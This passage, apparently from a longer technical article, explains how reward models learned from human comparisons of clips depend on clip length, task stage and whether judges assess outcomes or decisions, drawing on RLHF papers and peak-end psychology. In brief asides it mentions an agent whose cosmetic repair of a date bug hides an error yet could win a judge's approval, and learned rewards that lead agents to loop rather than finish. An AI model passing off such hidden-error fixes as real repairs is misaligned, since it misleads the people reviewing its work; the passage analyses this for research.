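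The result for fragments depends on strong assumptions. The learner must know exactly how often the judge prefers each fragment to every other, which takes unlimited repetition. The comparisons must also include a single transition against an empty fragment, because this fixes the absolute level of the reward. If the judge prefers the transition 73% of the time, for example, its reward is 1. It is unclear what a contractor comparing clips on a screen would be shown for the empty fragment. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work the case where fragments have a minimum or maximum length, which applies to anyone who collects clips.

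The judge must also make mistakes, more often when two fragments are close in value. A judge who never errs reveals only which fragment is better, not by how much. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that errorless comparisons of fixed-length clips can then fail to reveal the best behaviour. As a constructed illustration, suppose a robot can leave a building by jumping out of a window, for a reward of −10, or by taking two flights of stairs. If each flight gives −4, the stairs total −8 and are better than the jump. If each gives −6, the stairs total −12 and the jump is better. A perfect judge of single steps prefers one flight to the jump in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from these comparisons which route is better.

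A judge who errs as the formula predicts would prefer the flight 99.8% of the time in the first case and 98.2% in the second, so enough repeated comparisons would distinguish the two cases. Two-step clips would distinguish them immediately, because they show the whole staircase. But for any clip length, a staircase one flight longer than the clip creates the same problem.

Longer clips don't help if the outcome depends on luck. Suppose the robot can accept a bet with even chances of gaining some amount or losing 10, or decline and get 0. It should accept if the possible gain is 11 and decline if it is 9. But a perfect judge of outcomes, even when shown entire episodes, ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases. To learn what the robot should do, we would have to ask the judge about the bet itself, a unit that covers more than one possible episode.

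### The constant that equal-length clips cannot detect

Most experiments compare clips of equal length. Suppose the true reward in a constructed task is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. A three-step route to the goal earns −3, and wandering for ten steps until time runs out earns −10. If the reward model has learned each step's reward with 2 added, every step earns +1. The short route then earns +3 and wandering earns +10, so an agent maximizing the learned reward would avoid the goal.

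Comparing equal-length clips cannot correct this, just as it could not settle whether the agent fixing the date bug should pad its run with extra tests. The usual practice of shifting learned rewards to average zero does not help either. Here it would give every step a reward of 0, so the agent would earn the same total whether it arrived or wandered.

Knox and colleagues prove the general result for tasks in which episodes can differ in length. In their experiments with small grid worlds, where episodes end at a goal or a failure, reward models that summed step rewards performed very badly unless the researchers added information that determined the constant. This happened with both simulated and human preferences.

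Some standard test tasks can be solved with a constant reward of the right sign. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches it to balance. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward teaches the agent to get there quickly. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, a method can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward. A method that happens to be biased toward the right sign can therefore perform very well without having learned much from its judges. By default, the library raises an error if someone tries to train any of several common methods on tasks of this kind.

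Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes because the rule for ending an episode gives away information about the task, and they wanted the agent to depend on human feedback alone. In the robotics tasks, falling over no longer ended the episode but incurred a penalty, which the reward model had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid the ends of lives and episodes from the agent, so it experienced one continuous game.

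Equal-length episodes also make the constant harmless. If the agent in the constructed task stays at the goal for the remaining seven steps and earns 0 for each, the two episodes still earn −3 and −10. Adding 2 to every step, including those at the goal, changes the totals to 17 and 10, so the difference is still 7. This works only if the reward model learns that a step at the goal is better than a step of wandering, so judges have to see some clips from after the agent arrives.

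Knox and colleagues use a similar fix. They set the reward to 0 after a task ends and include clips that continue past the end of the task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) recommends the same zero-reward steps. Knox and colleagues call their fix imperfect because it assumes that judges place no value on the time after a task ends. If finishing early frees a robot for other useful work, judges may value that time quite highly, and the developer has then decided how much speed is worth without asking them.

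### If judges average instead of adding

All of this assumes that judges add up rewards. If a judge instead compares the average quality of two clips, each L steps long, the logistic formula applies to the difference between their summed rewards, divided by L.

A model that sums its step rewards can fit these choices perfectly by dividing each of the judge's step values by the clip length L. This is harmless if every clip has the same length and the agent maximises only the learned reward, because dividing all rewards by the same number does not change the ranking of policies.

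Clip length changes how much the learned rewards weigh against any reward or penalty the developer adds by hand. In a constructed example, the judge values running at 1 per step and standing still at 0, and the developer subtracts 0.05 per step of running for energy use. A model trained on 10-step clips gives running 0.1 per step, which leaves 0.05 after the penalty, so the robot runs. A model trained on 25-step clips gives 0.04, which leaves −0.01, so the robot stands still, even though the judge's opinions are the same. This is a scale effect in the geographers' sense, and it would not occur if the judge added up the values of the steps instead of averaging them.

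Christiano and colleagues remove the factor of L by rescaling the learned reward to a fixed spread before they combine it with a small fixed bonus for exploration. This also means that the developers, not the judges, set the balance between the learned reward and the bonus.

Showing clips of different lengths can solve the problem of the constant if judges add up the rewards in each clip, but not if they average them. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, a judge who adds prefers three steps of wandering to ten, so the model learns to give each step a negative reward. A judge who averages rates the two clips equally, and a model that sums can match this only by giving each step a reward of 0. A developer who mixes clip lengths therefore needs to know whether the judges add or average, because a wrong assumption could make the learned reward worse.

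### Scoring steps after judging clips

Even when judges score a clip by adding up the value of its steps, many ways of dividing the total among those steps fit their answers equally well. Most methods then train the agent on the step scores, which no judge checked directly.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces performance. Their model learns from comparisons of 64-step clips and scores each action's advantage, or how good the action is compared with optimal behaviour. They then trained policies for ten simulated robot-arm tasks, weighting each action either by its own score or by the total score of its clip. With 500 comparisons, policies trained on clip totals succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% for those trained on step scores, depending on the type of network. With 50 comparisons, the success rates were 51% to 52% for clip totals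 and 40% to 44% for step scores.

In another test, the reward model was trained once on 64-step clips, and only the length of the stretches used to train the policy was changed. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The judgements and the reward model were the same throughout, so the length of the stretches being scored can affect behaviour even when the length of the clips being judged does not change.

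Scoring larger units will not always work better. The clips came from four policies of different skill, so good actions tended to appear alongside other good actions, and a clip's total was a good indicator of the quality of each action in it. Taranovic and colleagues expect step scores to do better when a clip mixes good and bad actions. The cosmetic repair of the date bug is an example of such a mixed run.

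### Clips from different stages of a task

Two clips of the same length can also be a poor comparison if they come from different parts of a task. To open a window, a robot arm must first grasp the handle and then pull it. A judge who sees one clip of grasping and one of pulling is comparing two different jobs, and the answer gives little information about how to do either.

In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) call this stage misalignment. They showed people pairs of 20-step clips of an expert policy opening a window and asked which clip was more useful for completing the task. People clearly tended to prefer the later clip. That answer is reasonable, but the expert performed well in both clips, so the reward model mostly learns from it that pulling comes after grasping.

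A simplified task with a fixed chain of stages and several possible actions at each shows most clearly why comparing actions across stages requires extra queries. An agent only needs to know which action is best within each stage. Comparisons across stages also rank, for example, grasping actions against pulling actions, although the agent never chooses between them. Luan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such comparisons add a number of queries that grows slightly faster than the number of stages times the number of actions. If the judge's preference for some stages outweighs everything else, the number of extra queries grows with the square of the number of stages.

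Their method therefore favours pairs from the same stage. It has no list of stages, so it estimates how hard it is for the current policy to get from the states in one clip to the states in the other, and treats clips that are close in this sense as belonging together. It also favours pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, as an earlier method called PEBBLE does. On a task in which the arm opens a door, the success rates were:

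| Comparisons | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

Results with 500 comparisons varied a lot between runs, but the advantage at 2,000 is large. A simulated judge gave all the answers by comparing total true rewards, so the gain comes from asking more useful questions rather than from confusing people less. In a separate test, people more often recognised the two clips in STAIR's pairs as belonging to the same stage. Real judges would probably also find these pairs easier to compare, but the training runs did not test that.

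If clips were compared only within stages, a reward model could overvalue a whole stage. Suppose it adds 2 to every step of the grasping stage. Comparing two grasping clips cannot reveal this, for the same reason that comparing equal-length clips cannot reveal a constant added everywhere. An agent trained on that model might hold the handle for the rest of the episode, even if all episodes have the same length. This cannot happen in the simplified task, where every action moves the agent to the next stage, but it can with a real arm. STAIR favours pairs from the same stage but does not require them. Comparisons across stages are less informative about how to grasp or pull, but they are the ones that can teach the agent to move on.

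## A delivery game: judging outcomes or judging decisions

A judge can't see what happens after a clip ends, so they must either ignore the future or estimate it. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The scrape earns a negative reward, while nothing bad has happened yet in the first clip, so a judge who adds up the rewards in each clip prefers the first, although most people would probably prefer the second.

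### Partial return and regret

The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards inside it. If the clip passes through states s₀ to sₙ and earns rewards r₀ to rₙ₋₁, then

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

Christiano and colleagues put this quantity into the logistic formula. Knox and colleagues propose using regret instead, which is the expected return lost compared with optimal decisions.

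Let V(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. If every action has a certain result and there is no discounting, the regret of a single step is V(sₜ) − (rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)). This is what the agent could have earned before the step, minus what it earned on the step and can still earn afterwards. When we add up the steps of a clip, the values of the states in the middle cancel. For two steps,

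[V(s₀) − r₀ − V(s₁)] + [V(s₁) − r₁ − V(s₂)] = V(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + V(s₂))

and for a clip of any length,

regret = V(s₀) − (partial return + V(sₙ))

Lower regret is better, so the logistic formula becomes

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(B) − regret(A)))

In an example from the paper, an agent loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. One two-step clip shows it moving away from the goal, and another shows it moving towards the goal. Both have a partial return of −2, so a judge who adds up rewards is indifferent. Suppose both clips start six steps from the goal, where the best possible return is −6. After two steps away, the best remaining return is −8, so the regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. After two steps towards the goal, the best remaining return is −4, so the regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. The formula then predicts that the judge prefers the second clip 98% of the time.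 The two regrets don't depend on the starting distance.

If both agents now drive straight to the goal, their complete runs earn −10 and −6, which also differ by 4. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models make identical predictions for clips that start in the same state and run to the end of the task, if the result of each action is certain. A judge who uses regret therefore treats a short clip as if it were a whole run with an optimal ending. A developer who wrongly assumes that judges add up rewards will still correctly interpret their comparisons of complete runs from the same start, but may misread their comparisons of clips.

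When luck matters, Knox and colleagues replace what the agent received with what it could expect. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

regret = the sum over steps of V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Partial return measures the outcome while regret measures the decision, so buying a lottery ticket with a poor expected return has positive regret even in a clip where the ticket wins.

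### What the judgements can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if a judge compares every pair of clips of any one fixed length, as often as necessary, judgements based on regret always identify the optimal policies. A clip has zero regret only if every decision in it is optimal, so the clips the judge ranks highest show the best actions in every state. The proof holds whether or not the judge makes random errors.

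Judgements based on partial return can fail to reveal the optimal policies in three settings. Two of these are a judge who never errs, as with the stairs and the bet in the previous section, and a task whose episodes can differ in length, where equal-length clips leave a constant undetermined.

In the third setting, the judge sees clips of a single step, and the discount factor can't be inferred from those judgments. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or set off to collect a reward of 2 three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.46 now, so the agent should set off. With a factor of 0.7, it is worth 0.69, so the agent should take the 1. A judge who looks only at the reward in each step gives the same answers in both cases. This isn't a problem if the developer already knows the discount factor.

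A judge who uses regret distinguishes the two cases, because the first step of the longer route is a good decision in one and a bad decision in the other. When accepting the bet is the better choice, the judge also prefers a clip in which the robot accepts and loses over a clip in which it declines.

These advantages depend on the judge knowing what an optimal agent would do. This is a reasonable assumption for a drive across a small map, but someone reviewing a software repair may not know the best repair. The judge's mistakes about the future then enter the data along with their opinions about what is good.

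### What people did

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van also loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A cell may contain a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The designers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to work out, as in many real tasks.

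Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these amounts as sums of money, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who scored poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences. Excluding almost two thirds of the participants makes the data cleaner but the judges less typical of people who label clips for money.

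Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did. The average penalty, calculated as in the first section, was 0.573 for regret, 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for a coin toss. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 56%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person gave. The difference between the two models is real but small, and neither predicts individual choices well.

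The researchers also fitted a model that could weight the parts of regret freely, which reduced the penalty to 0.548. Relative to a weight of 1 for the rewards inside the clip, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of the final state and −0.53 for the value of the starting state. Regret would require 1 and −1, and partial return would require 0 for both. So people counted the future almost as much as the clip, but they allowed for a bad starting position only about half as much as regret requires.

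Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from these preferences, computed the best policy for each and scored that policy with the true rewards. With all the data, or as little as a tenth of it, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the policies learned with regret usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

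This comparison was fairly favorable to partial return. The researchers had collected a second batch of preferences to help it, including clips in which the van finishes early. Without those clips, the partial return model scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1, while the regret model scored 0.999. Most of that gap comes from the undetermined constant, so it is little evidence of how people judge.

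Regret also did better when simulated judges followed each model exactly. Across 100 random grid worlds, learning from 30 comparisons gave near-optimal policies in 83 worlds when the judges used regret and in 73 when they used partial return. With 3,000 comparisons, those numbers rose to 96 and 91. Regret judgements therefore seem more informative, as well as closer to what people do.

### Does clip length still matter?

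If a judge already takes the future into account, showing them more of it should matter less. Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated judges in 30 grid worlds, using clips of 1 to 20 steps. For each of seven data-set sizes, from 3 to 3,000 comparisons, they calculated the rank correlation between clip length and the share of worlds with near-optimal results. A correlation of 1 means longer clips always did better. The table gives the average of the seven correlations.

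| Simulated judge | Mean rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, no errors | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return, with errors | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret, no errors | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret, with errors | 0.47 | 0.016 |

With seven data-set sizes, 0.016 is the lowest p-value this test can give, and it means the correlation was positive at every size. The correlations measure how consistent the effect was, not how large. Longer clips helped a lot when the judge added up rewards without errors, and somewhat less when it made errors. For the regret judge with errors, the researchers saw no improvement in their plots and concluded that the effect was small. With error-free judges and 20-step clips, the two models performed about equally well, and partial return sometimes did slightly better.

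Longer clips also contain more behaviour per comparison, so this test does not isolate the effect of seeing further ahead. But the regret judge was given the same extra behaviour and gained little from it. A developer whose judges evaluate decisions might therefore be able to use short clips. However, the simulated regret judge calculated the future exactly, whereas a person has to guess, and a longer clip might improve the guess. The human participants saw only clips of up to three moves, so the study does not show how large any improvement would be.

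### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most software for learning rewards assumes partial return, yet people's choices look more like regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* works out what such software learns. The software finds a score for each step such that the sums over clips predict the judge's choices. If the judge uses regret, the score that does this is the optimal advantage

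A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is the negative of a step's regret. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every worse action.

In the example with the goal, a step towards it has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. The true reward for both is −1. An agent trained to maximise the advantage as if it were a reward still goes to the goal, because the best total it can get from any state is 0, and it gets that only by never making a suboptimal move. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. The discount factor no longer affects them, because the best future total is 0 from every state, however it is discounted.

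When each action has only one possible result, the advantage equals r + V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. This is potential shaping of the reward with V as the potential, which comparisons of whole episodes from the same starting state cannot detect. Training on the advantage can even be easier, because each step's score already reflects its later consequences. In simulations, agents learned faster from an approximate advantage than from the true reward.

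The trouble comes from errors in the approximation, especially in the constant that equal-length clips leave undetermined. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal gets 1.5 and a step away gets −0.5. Stepping away and back then earns 1, and an agent can repeat this forever instead of finishing. If the scores are too low, every loop loses reward and the agent has a reason to end the task as soon as possible, even if its job is to keep patrolling. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in its current state avoids both problems, because adding a constant doesn't change which action that is.

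The paper compares these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop's total was positive or negative. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task brings the best score in each state closer to 0 but doesn't fully remove the error.

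So the mistake is often harmless, which may help explain why the usual method works even though it describes people poorly. But the mistake causes another problem if the surroundings change. If the shortest road to the destination closes, an agent with the true reward of −1 per step can plan a new route, but advantages learned on the old map still favour the closed road.

The same reasoning suggests one way to interpret the usual training of chat assistants, which treats each reply as a single-step problem. Maximising one reply at a time makes sense if judges score each reply as a decision, because the score then already includes their estimate of what follows. If they score only the immediate outcome, ignoring the rest of the conversation needs a separate justification.

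### Changing how people judge

A developer could also try to influence people to give preferences that fit a chosen formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked which path "has better immediate outcomes", and to encourage people to judge by regret, they asked which "reflects better decision-making".

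The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the target model, assuming the model makes no random errors. In the third experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different rewards.

| Intervention | Target | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
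| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers works, but a developer who could calculate them would already have the reward function. Training people works without showing them the numbers during the comparisons, and its effect carried over to the new game for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and participants did report more difficulty concentrating. The control group was also at 73% already, which left less room for improvement.

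Changing the question is by far the easiest intervention. It moved people's answers about 10 percentage points towards partial return, but did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers also asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping they would take luck into account. The answers instead moved significantly closer to regret, which leaves luck out. It is evidently hard to predict how people will interpret a question.

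The first experiment had 39 to 43 people per group, but the others had only 9 or 10. The significance tests treat each comparison, rather than each person, as a data point. Fifty answers from one person are probably not independent, so the results for training and for the question are less certain than the p-values imply.

Better agreement with the target model usually came with better learned rewards, but not always. People trained in partial return made choices that matched that model much more closely, yet the rewards learned from their choices led to near-optimal driving less often than the rewards learned from the control group's. The likely reason is again the constant, since the researchers chose clips at random and few showed an early finish. Adding 50 simulated comparisons that included early finishes improved the results. In the space game, regret training improved the learned rewards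 without making people's choices fit regret any better, so explanations based on agreement alone look doubtful.

Whether these interventions repair the mismatch depends on what the developer wants to learn. They bring people's answers closer to the formula the software uses, but the people trained in partial return only partly accepted the rule they were following. When asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one with the higher score so far, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained in regret averaged 6.3 for the rule they were taught.

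That isn't necessarily a problem, because someone can report the score so far accurately even if they think it is a poor way to choose a path. The developer then has clean information about immediate rewards, and the learning algorithm has to estimate the later consequences. Under regret instructions, the judge has to estimate them instead, which is no easier. For the date bug, a judge asked about immediate outcomes could reasonably approve the cosmetic edit, because the program stops crashing. A judge asked about decision-making has a reason to object, but only if they realise that the edit hides the error.

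Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately collect both kinds of judgement. Partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. Keeping the two sets separate would also help a developer who wants to change the clip length. Longer clips leave less of the future to estimate, so people given no particular instructions might mix the two kinds of judgement differently at different lengths. Neither human study tested this, since no participant judged a clip longer than three moves.

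## Painful episodes and repeated bets: the whole against the sum of its parts

Psychologists have asked people to rate each moment of an episode as it passes and then rate the whole, using episodes much longer than the clips in the delivery game. The overall rating often doesn't match the moment-by-moment ratings, so the choice of unit can change the judge's opinion as well as the statistics computed from it.

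### Adding a milder ending

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, then went on for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant for most students. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

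Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial. Anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one, because the long trial contained the same 60 seconds and then 30 more. The students reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no improvement. In a repeat without the running reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the reporting did not cause the effect.

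Most of the students could say which trial had lasted longer, but this hardly influenced their choice. On average, they remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable. This pattern fits the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Duration neglect is the related finding that an episode's length has little effect on how people judge it afterwards.

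A person who labels AI behaviour judges a record of something they did not experience. An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman is closer to that situation. People read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, then judged the whole experience. They thought the series 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series only adds five more minutes of discomfort.

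| Rule for combining the ratings | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | Longer |
| Mean | 5 | 4.75 | Shorter |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 | Shorter |

A judge who simply averaged the moments would also prefer the longer episode, so this preference shows that people aren't adding up the moments, but not which rule they use instead.

### Evidence from patients

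Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied patients who reported their pain every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and rated the total pain afterwards. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports that the average of the pain at the worst and final moments correlated at 0.67 with the later rating. The length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, correlated at only 0.03. The physicians' ratings of their patients' overall discomfort followed the same pattern, so people who only observe an episode can also neglect its length.

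*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients that tested whether changing the end of a colonoscopy changes how patients remember it. For half of the patients, the doctors let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients did not know which group they were in. Their pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the longer ending and 2.5 without it, and they later rated their total discomfort at an average of 4.4 and 4.9, respectively. Over about the next five years, 53% of the first group and 48% of the second returned for another colonoscopy. The difference could easily be due to chance, although it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors found.

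The trial shows that a milder ending can improve the memory of a procedure, but it doesn't distinguish the peak-end rule from other explanations. Average pain over the whole procedure correlated at 0.56 with the later rating, compared with 0.44 for peak pain, 0.33 for final pain and 0.10 for duration. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes from many kinds of experience, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found that peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations. This was about as good as the plain average, while duration had essentially no effect. In *Questioning the End Effect*, Tully and Meyvis (2016) reproduce findings that seem to show people giving endings extra weight, but argue that other processes cause them and that a moment doesn't count for more simply because it comes last.

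The evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula. Duration neglect alone is enough to cause problems for a reward model that adds up step rewards, as the robotics example showed when judges averaged clips.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to people who review AI behaviour. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, review when the peak-end rule works. It works best for intense experiences that people judge soon afterwards. For long, varied experiences such as whole days and holidays, an average over the whole experience often predicts the overall judgement better. Duration also matters more when something draws attention to it. A reviewer reading the five steps of the date-bug repair judges them straight away but feels nothing like the pain of a colonoscopy,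 so the polished summary at the end could influence the verdict strongly or hardly at all.

### When an episode is worth the sum of its moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin also work out when it would be right to add moments up. They start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, with zero for a neutral moment. The total utility of an episode is the value it should have, given its moments. They propose three conditions:

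1. Adding a neutral period to an episode does not change its total utility.
2. Making a moment better never makes the total worse.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility makes the whole better.

Write u(t) for the instant utility at time t. With a technical assumption about continuity, they prove that the three conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

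∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v is some function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0. The integral is the continuous version of a sum over steps. It follows that the order of the moments is irrelevant, and that only the time spent at each level of pleasure or pain counts.

The cold-water choices cannot satisfy both of the first two conditions. Under the first condition, adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial makes it neither better nor worse. Under the second, making those seconds mildly painful cannot improve the episode. The result is the long trial, so it cannot be better than the short one. If the students used the peak-end rule or the mean, their choices violated the first condition. Adding a neutral moment to the series 2, 5, 8 lowers its peak-end score from 8 to 4, whereas making a moment more painful never lowers either measure.

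The randomised colonoscopy trial contradicts the same pair of conditions if the extra minutes were unpleasant, as Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe them. Duration neglect in the 1996 study conflicts with the first and third conditions, which together imply that an extra painful minute makes the whole worse, because an extra neutral minute would leave it unchanged. The 1996 evidence is less direct because the study compared different patients.

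The peak-end rule can also break the third condition when the episodes being compared are equally long. In a constructed example, an episode with pain levels 8, 2 scores 5 and one with levels 6, 6 scores 6, so the first is rated less bad. If both episodes gain a final moment at level 2, the first still scores 5 but the second drops to 4, which reverses the ranking. A reward model cannot learn a fixed ranking of the opening moments from such a judge, because the ranking depends on what follows.

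The three conditions are about feelings and would be much less plausible for events, because a strenuous walk is worth more after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin deal with this by requiring each moment's rating to include the effects of whatever came before, which is a demanding requirement. *Back to Kahneman* argues that episodes independent enough to add up may be hard to find. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems for indifference to timing and for separability, which the third condition implies.

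### One bet or two

A judge with a perfect memory can still value a whole differently from the sum of its parts. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, saying he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but he was happy to accept 100 such bets.

In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Benartzi and Thaler (1993) model this with a simple rule, which counts gains at face value and multiplies losses by 2.5. One bet is then worth

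0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25

Two bets win $400 a quarter of the time, win $100 half of the time, and lose $200 a quarter of the time. If the judge looks only at the combined result, the pair is worth

0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = 25

A judge who watches each bet separately values the same pair at −50. The gap widens with more bets, because wins cancel out more of the losses that a judge who sees only the total would otherwise feel.

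| Number of bets | Judged one at a time | Judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | −50 | 25 |
| 3 | −75 | 93.75 |
| 4 | −100 | 125 |

As a constructed extension of this example, suppose that a developer asks the judge to rate outcomes numerically, then fits a reward model with one score for a win, one for a loss, and 0 for declining. If the judge rates single bets, a win gets 200 and a loss gets −250. These average −25, so the trained agent declines every bet. If the judge rates two-bet sessions, two wins get 400, a win and a loss get 100, and two losses get −500. No pair of scores fits all three ratings, and the closest by least squares are 237.5 for a win and −212.5 for a loss. These average +12.5, so the agent accepts every bet. The model scores single bets in both cases, and only the unit that the judge rated differs.

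Samuelson proved that his colleague was inconsistent by the usual standard of expected utility, assuming that the colleague would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the series. The proof doesn't show which of the two answers he should give up. If only the final balance matters, judging the bets together seems right. If each loss is painful when it happens, refusing the bets could be reasonable.

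Benartzi and Thaler use the same idea to explain why people hold bonds. Since 1926 US stocks had returned about 7% a year after inflation, and treasury bills less than 1%. Someone saving for retirement may have a planning horizon of 30 years but an evaluation period of three months, because they open a letter from their fund every quarter and feel each loss. Using a more detailed model of how people weigh gains and losses, they calculate that investors would find stocks and bonds equally attractive if they evaluated their portfolios roughly once a year. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

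For a reward model, the evaluation period corresponds to the unit being judged, and the planning horizon to the span over which training optimises the policy. In Benartzi and Thaler's model, an investor who evaluates annually behaves much the same whether saving for next Christmas or for retirement. Similarly, training a policy over longer tasks will not undo the caution it learned from judgements of short ones.

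### A mistake, or something the moments miss?

Kahneman and colleagues think it was a mistake to choose the longer cold-water trial. None of the students mentioned an advantage that would justify the extra pain, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. In unpublished experiments, people who saw two pain profiles side by side almost always chose the one with less pain, although most followed the peak-end rule when they judged profiles one at a time.

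That is encouraging for reward models trained on comparisons, provided that judges can compare the two items moment by moment. The cold-water students also compared two episodes, but from memory. Someone who has just read two long agent runs may be comparing them largely from memory too.

A milder memory can still be useful, for example if it persuades a patient to return for cancer screening. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain if patients will then judge the whole episode less bad. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, sees a health benefit but objects to doing this without telling patients, and telling them might remove the effect. The health benefit comes from the later screening, so it does not make the students' judgement of the pain more accurate.

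For other values, the order of events is part of what people judge. When participants in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) assessed whether an agent behaved respectfully, they often relied on sequences of actions, such as whether it picked up garbage before collecting an apple or entered an area that another agent had already visited. Such judgments require looking at more than one moment, and they don't reflect a failure of memory. Likewise, in the date-bug repair, running the tests after the edit is more useful for checking it than running them before. Ignoring order makes sense for the total amount of pain, but a developer who ignored it when judging respect or careful engineering would discard something that people value.

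### Reward models that depend on history

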